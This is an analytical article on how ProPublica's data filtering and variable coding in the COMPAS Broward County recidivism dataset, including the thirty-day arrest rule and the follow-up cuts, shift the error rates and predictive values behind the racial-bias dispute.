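# How data filtering and variable coding in the COMPAS recidivism dataset affect findings of racial bias

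## The COMPAS scores, the Broward County records and the ways of measuring racial disparity

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial risk assessment tool that courts, jails and probation agencies in the United States use to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. Northpointe, now called Equivant, first developed it in 1998. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues of the tool's use in Broward County, Florida. *Machine Bias* reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica also released the records behind the story, which Barenstein, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), described as perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness.

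"Bias" has meant several different quantities in the debate that followed. Most are simple proportions from a table of scores and outcomes, and one is a regression coefficient. Dropping records or coding a variable differently does not affect them all in the same way.

### From questionnaire to risk band

Most people booked into the Broward jail answer a COMPAS questionnaire. It has more than 130 items, and staff fill in some of them from official records. According to Barenstein, about 69 percent of the defendants in ProPublica's data seem to have taken it on the day they entered jail or the day after. The screening date is the day the software calculates the score. Each pretrial defendant receives at least three scores, for general recidivism (any new offence), violent recidivism and failure to appear in court. The main dispute is about the general score.

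The COMPAS score that a judge sees ranks a person against other offenders on a scale of 1 to 10. According to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), an equation first produces a raw score, which for general recidivism ran from −2.84 to 1.87 in the company's reference data. The software then compares this score with those of a "norm group", which Northpointe has sorted from lowest to highest and divided into ten roughly equal parts. A raw score in the lowest tenth becomes a 1, and one in the highest tenth becomes a 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. In the composite norm group of 7,381 people, the line between low and medium fell at a raw score of about −0.4.

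A score of 8 means that the person looks riskier than roughly 70 percent of the norm group, not that they have an 80 percent chance of reoffending. If the norm group consisted of unusually dangerous people, even a low score could go with considerable risk. Agencies choose their own norm group, so the same raw score can become a different decile in different places. Northpointe later complained that ProPublica had not controlled for this. ProPublica replied that it had used the bands the tool gave each defendant. That is a good answer if the question is which label a court saw, but a weaker one if it is how much risk the label represented.

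### How ProPublica joined scores to arrests

No agency held a file that linked COMPAS scores to later offences, so ProPublica built one. It explains in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* that it chose Broward because the county is large and uses COMPAS in pretrial release decisions, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request to the sheriff's office, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial.

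The journalists downloaded around 80,000 criminal records from the county court clerk's website, covering offences before and after the screening date, up to 1 April 2016. They added the sheriff's jail records from January 2013 to April 2016 and prison records from the Florida Department of Corrections, which showed when a person was locked up and so had little chance to reoffend. They used the race that the sheriff's office had recorded for each defendant.

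ProPublica had no common identity number to link the sources, so it matched people by first name, last name and date of birth. Florida State University researchers had used the same method in a 2010 validation study of COMPAS in Broward. This method can fail when a clerk mistypes a name or birth date. ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found wrong matches in 3.75 percent of them (plus or minus 1.8 percentage points). Errors at that rate could hardly produce the racial gaps described below on their own, but ProPublica did not report whether the rate was the same for Black and white defendants.

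Recidivism in these data means a new recorded offence after screening, and for most purposes one within two years. Offences that never led to an arrest or a charge do not appear. ProPublica produced a two-year file of 7,214 people from the joined records and used it to count errors. For its regressions, it used a filtered file of 6,172 people. This file was smaller chiefly because ProPublica required the arrest or charge tied to a score to fall within 30 days of the screening date (the thirty-day rule).

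### Four measures from one table

ProPublica reduced the ten scores to two labels by combining medium and high scores as "higher risk" and keeping low scores separate. With two labels and two outcomes, each defendant in a group falls into one of four cells. The two-year file has 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, who together make up about 85 percent of the total.

| Group and outcome within two years | Low | Higher risk | Total |
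|---|---|---|---|
| Black, did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, reoffended | 461 | 505 | 966 |

Most of the debate concerns four proportions from this table. The base rate is the share of a group recorded as reoffending. The false positive rate is the share labelled higher risk among people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rate is the share labelled low among people who did. The positive predictive value is the share who reoffended among people labelled higher risk.

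| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,901 / 3,696 = 51.4% | 966 / 2,454 = 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 805 / 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 / 1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 532 / 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 / 966 = 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 / 854 = 59.1% |

In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica wrote that 45 percent of Black "higher risk defendants" had been misclassified, but the 45 percent is a share of Black defendants who did not reoffend. Among Black defendants with a higher-risk label, 805 of 2,174 (37 percent) did not reoffend, compared with 41 percent of white defendants with that label. Mixing up the two denominators reverses the direction of the disparity, because the error rate is higher for Black defendants among people who did not reoffend but higher for white defendants among people labeled higher risk.

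### What ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about

ProPublica's finding of racial bias rests on two error rates, both of which favoured white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 45 percent of Black defendants higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had given low scores to 48 percent of white defendants and 28 percent of Black defendants.

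Northpointe answered in a 37-page critique that a higher-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups, since 63 percent of the Black defendants and 59 percent of the white defendants with that label reoffended. On this view, a judge, who sees the label before the outcome is known, needs to know only that it means the same thing regardless of the defendant's race. The company called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups with different score distributions.

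ProPublica did not contest the 63 and 59 percent, which were its own figures, but replied that the matter looks different to the people being scored. COMPAS had put 59 percent of Black defendants in the higher-risk group, while 51 percent reoffended. For white defendants, the figures were 35 and 39 percent. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from a sentencing judge's point of view but biased from a defendant's.

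The importance of the error rates depends on how the labels are used. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers a simple policy that gives everyone labelled high risk a longer penalty and everyone else a shorter one. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average penalties of the two groups then differ by the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the long and short penalties. If a higher-risk label added ten days in jail, Black defendants in Broward who did not reoffend would serve about four and a half extra days on average, and white defendants who did not reoffend a little over two. If the label led to help instead of punishment, the same gap would mean that, among defendants who did not reoffend, a larger share of Black than white defendants received help.

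### Why both kinds of equality cannot hold

Chouldechova showed that a single equation ties the four measures together. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. Of these, *Np* reoffend, and the tool gives a higher-risk label to all but the false negatives, which makes *Np*(1 − FNR) correct labels. For every correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, by the definition of the positive predictive value. Dividing the wrong labels by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

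$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times(1-\text{FNR})$$

The equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any two-by-two table, however the labels were produced. In the two-year file, the three factors for Black defendants are 1.059, 0.588 and 0.720, with a product of 0.448. For white defendants they are 0.649, 0.691 and 0.523, with a product of 0.235.

If, in both groups, 60 percent of the people labelled higher risk had reoffended and the tool had missed 40 percent of reoffenders, the second and third factors would multiply to 0.4 for each group. The first factor would still differ because the base rates do, so the false positive rates would be 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. Making the false positive rates equal at, say, 35 percent while keeping the 60 percent would make the false negative rates unequal, because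 the tool would then have to miss half of the Black reoffenders and only 19 percent of the white ones.

The conflict between equal positive predictive values and equal error rates disappears if the groups have equal base rates, or if the tool never errs, since the positive predictive value is then 100 percent and both error rates are zero. COMPAS is far from error-free. ProPublica calculated that the ten-point score correctly ranked the risk of a randomly chosen pair of defendants about 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

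Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that does not depend on the choice of cutoff score. They considered three conditions: people given a certain probability of reoffending do reoffend at that rate in each group (calibration), non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and reoffenders do too. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. Even meeting the conditions approximately requires data that come close to one of those two cases. The theorem also applies to scores that people assign by judgement.

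These results explain why COMPAS could not have passed both tests in Broward, but they do not show that the gap had to be as large as it was. The Black false positive rate is 1.91 times the white one, and the equation splits that ratio into three factors: 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 0.85 from the slightly higher positive predictive value for Black defendants, and 1.38 from the larger share of Black reoffenders labeled higher risk. The last factor depends on how the scores are spread within each group and on ProPublica's cutoff between low and higher risk, but Chouldechova found that substantial gaps in the error rates remained with the cutoff between 7 and 8.

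ProPublica denied that it had overlooked base rates and pointed to another statistic, the likelihood ratio. This is the share of reoffenders with a higher-risk label divided by the share of non-reoffenders with one, and it was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica wrongly took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with a higher score, when the reverse was true according to its own table. A likelihood ratio measures how much the label should raise the odds of reoffending above the group's starting odds, which are lower for white defendants. Multiplying the starting odds by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 1.70 to 1 for Black defendants and 1.45 to 1 for white defendants, equivalent to the same 63 and 59 percent as before. When base rates differ, equal predictive values require unequal likelihood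 ratios, so this statistic adds no independent evidence of bias.

### How a choice about data can move one measure and not another

A decade later, the usual conclusion is that both sides were right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches it too, citing ProPublica's percentages and explaining that the two sides measured different things. The arithmetic is correct, but it treats the number of people in each of the four cells as fixed, when those numbers depend on decisions ProPublica made when it built its files.

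The layout of the table shows which measures a filtering or coding decision can affect. Both error rates are shares of a row, which groups people with the same outcome, while the positive predictive value is a share of a column, which groups people with the same label. The base rate compares the row totals. To illustrate, one hypothetical filter removes a random half of the white reoffenders, and another removes a random half of the white defendants with low scores.

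| White defendants | As published | Half of reoffenders removed | Half of low scorers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 39.4% | 24.5% | 44.5% |
| False positive rate | 23.5% | 23.5% | 38.0% |
| False negative rate | 47.7% | 47.7% | 31.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 59.1% | 42.0% | 59.1% |

Removing reoffenders lowers the positive predictive value, the accuracy figure Northpointe relied on, but doesn't change the false positive rate ProPublica used as evidence. Removing low scorers changes the false positive rate but not the positive predictive value. Each side would therefore miss one of these distortions if it checked only its preferred measure. The real file contains a surplus of reoffenders, and removing them has an effect close to the first case. When Barenstein did so, the positive predictive value for Black defendants fell from 63 to 55 percent, while their false positive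 rate stayed at 45 percent.

A filter can change a measure substantially without changing the racial disparity much. If a filter removed half of the reoffenders from both groups, the positive predictive values would fall to 46 percent for Black defendants and 42 percent for white defendants, but the four-point gap would remain. If it removed half of the low scorers among white defendants only, the gap in false positive rates would shrink from 21 points to 7. A filter distorts a racial comparison most when it removes people at rates that differ both by race and by score or outcome.

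### What a logistic regression adds

The two-by-two tables compare whole groups, and the Black and white defendants in Broward also differed in age and criminal record, both of which matter to a risk score. A logistic regression is a statistical model of a yes-or-no result that tries to separate such influences. In ProPublica's main model the result was whether a defendant received a medium or high score instead of a low one. If *q* is the probability of a higher score, the model has the form

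$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\cdot\text{Black} + c_1x_1 + c_2x_2 + \dots$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a higher score. "Black" is 1 for a Black defendant and 0 otherwise, and the *x* terms are covariates, characteristics that the model holds constant, such as sex or the number of prior offences. Other racial groups have their own terms, except white defendants, who are the reference category. The race coefficient *b* therefore compares a Black defendant with a white defendant who has the same values on every covariate. A coefficient of zero means equal odds. A coefficient of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 1.65, which raises a 50 percent chance of a higher score to 62 percent and a 10 percent chance to about 15 percent.

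ProPublica offered its regression, which included later reoffending as a covariate, as its main answer to the objection about base rates. But the error rates already hold reoffending constant. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk label were 805 to 990 for Black defendants and 349 to 1,139 for white defendants, an odds ratio of 2.65. Among reoffenders, the ratio was 2.35. A model with race and reoffending alone would therefore reproduce the disputed gap as a positive race coefficient, so ProPublica's regression adds information only through its other covariates. ProPublica found that the coefficient stayed positive after it included age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, and concluded that these did not explain the gap.

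Northpointe called ProPublica's regression model misspecified. ProPublica replied that it was testing whether race was associated with high scores among otherwise similar people, not trying to predict reoffending. That is a legitimate question, but the model treats people as similar based only on its covariates and how an analyst has coded them. The race coefficient measures the difference in scores that remains after the model adjusts for the other covariates, not whether COMPAS uses race as an input. If an adjustment is too coarse, the coefficient can include part of the effect of age or criminal record.

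## Which people were left out before the published files were made

The Broward sheriff's office scored 18,610 people in 2013 and 2014, but ProPublica calculated its error rates from only 7,214 of them. The other 11,396 were left out in four steps, and ProPublica gave a reason for three of those steps.

| Step | People removed | People left | ProPublica's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone scored in 2013 and 2014 | – | 18,610 | – |
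| Drop scores from probation, parole and other stages | 6,853 | 11,757 | Broward mainly uses the score before trial |
| Drop the last 756 person numbers | 756 | 11,001 | None given |
| Drop people with no case to match the score | 670 | 10,331 | No charges found |
| Drop people with under two years of follow-up | 3,117 | 7,214 | Too little information on reoffending |

The thirty-day rule later cuts the file to 6,172 for the regressions.

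The 18,610 people were already only some of those arrested in the county. ProPublica wrote that most defendants answer the questionnaire at booking, but *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*, a 2010 Florida State University study, suggests that a much smaller share did. The jail recorded about 64,000 bookings a year in 2009 and early 2010, and pretrial staff completed 9,408 assessments in 2009, roughly one for every seven bookings. Staff assessed people only at the main jail, not at the three satellite booking sites. They also skipped people who refused the interview, were likely to post a very low bond, or were released with a notice to appear in court, as well as some women sent to the women's jail. These exclusions don't harm a study of the tool's errors among the people it scored, but they do mean that the base rates in ProPublica's files are not those of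 everyone arrested in Broward.

### Scores from outside the pretrial stage

The largest cut removed 37 percent of the people scored and is the easiest to defend. ProPublica wanted to study decisions about release before trial, so it discarded scores from the sheriff's office's probation and day-reporting divisions, where staff set supervision levels and made referrals to social services.

The choice could still affect the racial comparison. People on probation have been convicted, and their scores and reoffending may differ from those of people who have just been arrested. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), whom Barenstein cites, objected that the recidivism score may suit probation decisions better than pretrial ones. If so, ProPublica did not test the score in the setting it suits best. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) kept the same restriction when they rebuilt the data for *The age of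 secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, and Barenstein also started from the pretrial group, so neither analysis shows whether the error rates would differ among the 6,853 people left out.

### The last 756 person numbers and the 719 people without a case

ProPublica numbered the 11,757 pretrial defendants. Barenstein noticed that everyone numbered 11002 to 11757 is missing from the two-year file, and found no explanation. The numbers don't follow the order of screening, and many of these 756 people were screened early enough for two years of follow-up, so they were not left out as a way of excluding people screened late. Because the missing numbers form a single block at the end of the list, an interrupted processing run seems more likely than a deliberate exclusion, but this is a guess.

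ProPublica did explain the other removal. For 719 people, it could find no criminal case to go with the score. According to Responsibly's *Demo*, a worked example from a fairness-auditing toolkit that repeats the notes in ProPublica's analysis, ProPublica marked these people −1 in the reoffending column, where everyone else has a 0 or a 1. Forty-nine of them belonged to the missing block, so this step removes only 670 more. Anyone who answered the questionnaire in jail should have a case, so the likely cause is a missing charge or a name that did not match. Later charges could be missing for the same reason, so counting these people as non-reoffenders would be risky. According to Barenstein, however, ProPublica kept them in the data behind its error rates for violent reoffending.

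The unexplained block resembles the rest of the file in the share of people who had no case, which was 6.5 percent of the 756 people in the block and 6.1 percent of the other 11,001.

Barenstein also left out both groups, to stay comparable with ProPublica, so the corrected error rates in that paper do not measure the effect of these removals. The possible effect of leaving out the 1,426 people can be roughly estimated by assuming that they would have entered the two-year file at the same rate as everyone else, with the same mix of race and outcome. They would then have added about 248 Black and 205 white defendants who did not reoffend. If all of those Black defendants had low scores and all of those white defendants had higher-risk labels, the false positive rates would be 39 percent for Black defendants and 33 percent for white defendants, instead of 45 and 23. The rate for Black defendants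 would still be higher, even in this extreme case. The positive predictive values are only four points apart, so that gap is easier to close. They would be about equal if, among the added defendants with higher-risk labels, half of the Black defendants and three quarters of the white defendants had reoffended.

### From 10,331 to 7,214

ProPublica then removed people with less than two years of information. In practice, nearly everyone it removed had no new offence. By Barenstein's count, the number of people with no new offence fell from 6,858 to 3,743. The number of reoffenders fell only from 3,473 to 3,471, because ProPublica set no cutoff date for them. The two reoffenders it removed had no valid score category.

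The racial make-up of the file hardly changed. ProPublica's survival analysis, which used 10,314 of the 10,331 people, included 5,147 Black and 3,569 white defendants. The two-year file has 72 percent as many Black defendants and 69 percent as many white ones. A difference in that direction would be expected from a rule that exempts reoffenders from removal, since the recorded base rate is higher for Black defendants. This rule is the only step in the count that anyone has tested directly. Barenstein's correction for it lowered the positive predictive values and left the gap in false positive rates in place.

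### Wrong matches and missed matches

ProPublica matched records by name and date of birth, which differed slightly from the Florida State method it cited. The Florida State researchers accepted either a full name or a last name with a birth date, and also required the assessment to fall within 31 days of the jail booking. They had to match this way because the COMPAS records lacked the jail's booking number.

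In ProPublica's sample of 400, 3.75 percent of the scores were joined to the wrong criminal records. A missed match is harder to spot. If a clerk misspelled a name on a later charge, the person appears in the file as someone who did not reoffend.

Missed matches would raise the false positive rate more for Black defendants than for white defendants, even if they were equally common in both groups. Each one causes a reoffender to be counted as a non-reoffender, and 72 percent of Black reoffenders have a higher-risk label, compared with 52 percent of white reoffenders. But the effect is small. If the records had missed 3.75 percent of reoffenders in each group, correcting this would lower the false positive rate from 44.8 to 43.7 percent for Black defendants and from 23.5 to 22.7 percent for white defendants. If the records had missed twice that share of Black reoffenders and no white ones,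 the corrected rate for Black defendants would still be about 42 percent.

Barenstein did not examine the matching. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 200 datasets, lists clerical errors and mismatches among the weaknesses of the COMPAS data but does not estimate their effect. Rudin and colleagues found people with long records of serious charges, including one with 40 prior charges, who had the lowest possible score for violent recidivism. Either a wrong match or a mistake in entering the COMPAS answers could produce such a case, and the public files are not enough to tell which happened.

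### People screened more than once

Barenstein counted 688 people in the pretrial file with more than one screening date. ProPublica kept one date for each but did not explain how it chose. Barenstein did not investigate the choice, reasoning that so few people should not affect the paper's main findings.

The choice of screening date for the 688 people with more than one pretrial screening could change the base rate of reoffending by more than their 6 percent share of the pretrial group suggests. A second screening often means a second arrest. If ProPublica kept the first date, that arrest could count as reoffending. If it kept the last, the arrest would become the current case, and the person might be recorded as a non-reoffender with a longer criminal record and perhaps a higher score. The 688 are equal in number to a fifth of the 3,473 people recorded as reoffending, but some may not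 have reoffended, since someone might return to jail for missing a hearing, which ProPublica did not count. The choice of date would also affect the racial comparison if repeat screenings were more common in one group.

Rudin and colleagues avoided the choice by treating each screening date as a separate observation, with criminal history calculated up to that date. When a person had several scores from the same day, they used the score with the larger identification number, because nothing else distinguished the scores. This method keeps every screening but gives more weight to people with repeat arrests.

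### Gaps in the county's own records

Very few people in the data have screening dates in June or July 2013. Barenstein found the same dip in the raw scores, so it arose before ProPublica processed the data. The people who appear in those months resembled the rest in the respects Barenstein checked, except that they waited an average of 3.3 days between entering jail and screening, compared with 0.6 days for everyone else. Because the missing people come from only two months of 24, they would have to be very unusual to change the racial gap much.

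Offences outside Broward are a more serious omission. Criminal Justice Datasheets' *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) Datasheet* states that the charges come only from the county's database, so offences elsewhere count neither as recidivism nor as priors. Barenstein adds that some people may have moved out of Florida or died during the follow-up. They would appear in the files as people who had not reoffended.

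If the missing offences were spread evenly between Black and white defendants, they would have the same effect as the missed matches described above. An uneven spread could matter more, especially for positive predictive value, the measure Northpointe relied on. Suppose the county's records missed one in ten white reoffenders and no Black ones, and that the missing reoffenders had the same mix of labels as the recorded ones. Restoring them would raise the white positive predictive value from 59 to 66 percent, above the Black figure of 63. It would also lower the white false positive rate from 23 to 21 percent, widening the gap ProPublica reported. If the records instead missed one in ten Black reoffenders and no white ones, restoring them would raise the Black positive predictive value to 70 percent and lower the Black false positive rate to 41 percent. Nobody has measured how many offences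 are missing for each group. Until someone does, the finding that a higher-risk label was slightly more accurate for Black defendants is fragile, while the finding of unequal false positive rates is much less so.

### What a later researcher can rebuild

ProPublica's online repository, *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'*, contains the analysis notebook and a database of criminal histories, jail and prison time, demographics and scores. It does not contain the program that turned the raw records into one row per person, so Rudin and colleagues had to write their own. The datasheet lists the preprocessing software as available, which is true of the filters in the notebook but not of the earlier steps.

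Several of those steps can still be reversed. The 756 people are still in the pretrial file, so a researcher can put them back and apply a consistent follow-up rule to everyone. A researcher can also choose a different screening date for people who were assessed more than once. Baselight, which hosts a copy of the raw scores, lists 60,843 rows. At three scores per assessment, that makes 20,281 assessments of the 18,610 people. Comparing those dates with the ones in the two-year file might show which date ProPublica chose when a person had more than one.

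The pretrial restriction can be only partly reversed. The raw file still has the discarded scores, with columns for ethnicity, agency and legal status, but ProPublica collected later arrests only for the pretrial group. Calculating error rates for the other 6,853 people would require searching the court records again, as would finding cases for the 719 people without one or charges filed under a misspelled name. Filling the gap in mid-2013 would require another request to the county, and finding offences elsewhere would require records from other jurisdictions.

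Rudin and colleagues' rebuilt dataset is the best available test of ProPublica's data processing as a whole. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, in the version published in 2020, repeats ProPublica's regression on 5,759 observations from the rebuilt data. The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.521, compared with ProPublica's 0.477, a difference smaller than the standard error of either estimate. Black defendants' odds of getting a higher score were 1.68 times those of comparable white defendants, instead of 1.61 times. Other coefficients changed much more. The one for each prior offence fell from 0.269 to 0.155, and the one for later reoffending fell from 0.686 to 0.492. The race coefficient therefore does not depend on a peculiarity of ProPublica's unpublished code. But the rebuild changed the treatment of repeat screenings, the counting of charges and the follow-up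 rule together, so effects in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

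## The rule that an arrest must fall within thirty days of the screening

ProPublica's regression compares defendants who face charges of similar seriousness, so ProPublica had to match each COMPAS score to the arrest that led to it. The sheriff's records gave no case numbers for the scores, so ProPublica looked for an arrest close to the screening date and assumed that this arrest had prompted the assessment. If the arrest was more than 30 days from the screening date, ProPublica left the person out of the regression.

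This rule accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two-year file of 7,214 people and the filtered file of 6,172. ProPublica calculated its error rates from the larger file, explaining that it could tabulate scores and outcomes without information about a defendant's case. The two best-known pieces of evidence in *Machine Bias* are therefore based on slightly different groups of people.

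### The column and the filter

The rule uses the column `days_b_screening_arrest`, which counts the days from the screening to the arrest. A negative number means that the arrest came first. Laine's bachelor's thesis notebook, *Bachelors_thesis_analyses.ipynb*, includes the record of a man who entered jail on 13 August 2013 and answered the questionnaire on 14 August, and his value is −1. Values of 0 and −1 should be the most common, since most defendants seem to have taken the questionnaire within a day of entering jail.

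"Arrest" here seems to mean entry into jail. In the sample records that give a number of days between screening and arrest, that number matches the jail date, and the separate column for the arrest date is empty. Another record has no custody dates and no number of days, even though the file lists a charge dated one day before the screening. The filter removes this man, who had a score of 8 and no recorded new offence, because a missing value cannot satisfy the requirement that the number be between −30 and 30.

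ProPublica's notebook applies the test together with three companion rules. Responsibly reproduces them in its own code as follows.

| Condition for keeping a record | Meaning | People removed from the two-year file |
|---|---|---|
| `days_b_screening_arrest` from −30 to 30 | The arrest was at most 30 days before or after the screening | At least 1,040, including those with no value |
| `is_recid != -1` | ProPublica found a case to go with the score | None |
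| `c_charge_degree != 'O'` | The charge was not an ordinary traffic offence | At most 2 |
| `score_text != 'N/A'` | The person has a valid score category | None |

Two of the companion rules remove no one, because ProPublica had already dropped the people without a case or a valid score category, as Barenstein's counts show. For traffic offences, a note in the notebook mentions only two cases.

Most of the people removed have a recorded arrest date. *Fairness and Missing Values* (Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues, 2019) counts 314 people in the two-year file who lack a value in at least one of three columns, including `days_b_screening_arrest`. Missing dates can therefore explain at most 314 of the 1,042 removals. At least 728 people, about 70 percent of those removed, had a recorded date outside the window.

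The figure of 726 is surprisingly high, because ProPublica wrote that it had already matched scores to cases with an arrest or charge date within 30 days of the assessment. Some of the 726 may have had a charge date inside the window and a jail date outside it. But the matching also seems to have been looser than ProPublica described. In a copy of a wider version of the data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, the gap between screening and arrest runs from −597 to about 1,060 days, and the linked offence is up to 9,490 days (26 years) from the screening. An offence that old is unlikely to be the reason for the assessment, so some filter was necessary, but ProPublica did not explain why it chose 30 days.

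### What the filter changes

The filter removes almost the same share of Black and white defendants.

| Group | Two-year file | Filtered file | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7,214 | 6,172 | 14.4% |
| Black defendants | 3,696 | 3,175 | 14.1% |
| White defendants | 2,454 | 2,103 | 14.3% |
| All other defendants | 1,064 | 894 | 16.0% |
| Reoffended within two years | 3,251 | 2,809 | 13.6% |
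| Did not reoffend | 3,963 | 3,363 | 15.1% |

The filter raises the recorded rate of reoffending only from 45.1 to 45.5 percent, so it does not remove the surplus of reoffenders that Barenstein found. The error rates also change little. The table compares the rates Responsibly calculated for the filtered file with ProPublica's figures for the two-year file.

| Measure | Black, two-year file | Black, filtered file | White, two-year file | White, filtered file |
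|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51.4% | 52.3% | 39.4% | 39.1% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 42.3% | 23.5% | 22.0% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 28.5% | 47.7% | 49.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 65.0% | 59.1% | 59.5% |

Filtering shrinks the gap in false positive rates from 21.4 to 20.3 points and widens the gap in false negative rates from 19.7 to 21.2 points. ProPublica would have reported much the same disparities from either file. The gap in positive predictive values grows from 3.8 to 5.5 points, so a higher-risk label looks a little more accurate for Black defendants, relative to white defendants, than it did before.

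Northpointe had pointed out that the scores performed best in the sample with complete case records. ProPublica called this "correct but misleading" and attributed the difference to follow-up time, because its survival analysis included people it had observed for less than two years. But accuracy also differs slightly between the two-year file and the filtered file, which have the same follow-up rule. Filtering raises the share of labels that matched the outcome from 63.8 to 64.9 percent for Black defendants and from 67.0 to 67.2 percent for white defendants. The thirty-day rule therefore makes COMPAS look slightly more accurate, mainly for Black defendants.

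### The people removed had higher scores

The filter can remove equal shares of each group and still remove people who differ from those it keeps. Subtracting the counts left after filtering from those in ProPublica's original table gives the score and outcome of everyone the filter removed.

| Group and outcome within two years | Low scorers removed | Higher-risk scorers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Black, did not reoffend | 117 of 990 (11.8%) | 164 of 805 (20.4%) |
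| Black, reoffended | 59 of 532 (11.1%) | 181 of 1,369 (13.2%) |
| White, did not reoffend | 140 of 1,139 (12.3%) | 67 of 349 (19.2%) |
| White, reoffended | 53 of 461 (11.5%) | 91 of 505 (18.0%) |

Sixty-six percent of the Black defendants removed by the filter had a higher-risk label, compared with 58 percent of those kept. For white defendants, the figures are 45 and 33 percent. The filter removes about a fifth of the false positives in each group but only about an eighth of the non-reoffenders with low scores, so both false positive rates fall. The gap between the rates hardly changes because the filter disproportionately removes higher-scoring defendants to nearly the same degree in both groups.

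Reoffenders with a higher-risk label are the exception. The filter removes 13 percent of the Black defendants in this group and 18 percent of the white defendants. Among all Black defendants with a higher-risk label, the filter is therefore more likely to remove those who did not reoffend, which raises the positive predictive value for Black defendants by two points. Among white defendants with that label, it removes reoffenders and non-reoffenders at almost the same rate, so the value barely changes.

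The racial gap in reoffending was also smaller among the people removed than among those kept. Of those removed, 46 percent of the Black defendants and 41 percent of the white defendants reoffended, a gap of 5 points, compared with 13 points among those kept. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found a difference in the same direction for the 314 people with missing values, among whom the gap in recorded reoffending between white defendants and everyone else was 7.2 points, compared with 9.2 points in the rest of the file. With only 314 people, that two-point difference could easily be chance. However, the study's statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the values were missing completely at random, the condition under which dropping incomplete rows is safe.

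Nobody has established why the people removed had higher scores. One possible reason is that people with long records have been jailed several times, which gives more chances to link a score to the wrong stay. Others may have spent more than 30 days in jail before staff assessed them. The rule could also remove someone arrested on an old warrant if ProPublica linked the score to a different jail stay, although a long delay between offence and arrest should not matter when the jail date is right.

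Arrests after the screening could cause a more serious problem. In the wider file on Hugging Face, the arrest that supposedly led to a score can come almost three years after it. Some of these may be returns to jail in the same case, for example to serve a sentence. But if the later arrest was for a new offence and ProPublica treated it as the original one, the file could list the person as a non-reoffender. The error tables would then depend on how arrests were matched to scores, despite ProPublica's view that the tables needed no case information.

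Even if every non-reoffender removed by the filter had in fact reoffended, the racial gaps in false positive rate and positive predictive value would remain about as large as before. The correct false positive rates would be those of the filtered file, 42 percent for Black defendants and 22 percent for white defendants. The positive predictive values in the full file would rise to 71 and 67 percent. COMPAS would therefore look considerably more accurate than ProPublica reported.

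### What the rule means for the regression

ProPublica published its regression only for the filtered file. The counts above give some idea of how including the other 1,042 people might have changed the result. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk label for Black defendants were 2.65 times those for white defendants in the two-year file and 2.60 times in the filtered file. Among reoffenders, the ratio was 2.35 in the two-year file and 2.48 in the filtered file. The association between race and score, before the regression adjusts for other variables, is therefore nearly the same in both files.

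These ratios do not adjust for age or criminal record, so they cannot show how the final race coefficient would change. A researcher could easily test this by running the model on both files without the variable for whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour, and comparing the race coefficients. That variable is the covariate that most clearly depends on the linked case. The number of prior offences would need more care, since a wrong match could also shift the cutoff for counting an offence as a prior.

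### How Rudin and colleagues identify the current offence

Rudin and colleagues also used a 30-day limit when they rebuilt the data, but applied it differently. They took the most recent charge on or before the screening date and treated every charge from that day as part of the current offence. If there was no charge in the 30 days before the screening, they recorded the current offence as missing and excluded the person only from analyses that required criminal history.

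Rudin and colleagues' window excludes arrests after the screening, whereas ProPublica's allows them up to 30 days afterwards. Suppose police charge someone on 1 March, jail staff assess the person on 2 March, and police arrest the person again for a new offence on 20 March. Under Rudin and colleagues' rule, the 1 March charge is the current offence and the 20 March arrest counts as recidivism. In ProPublica's file, a record linked to the 20 March arrest would show a gap of 18 days and pass the filter. The one-sided rule is better because an arrest after the assessment cannot have prompted it.

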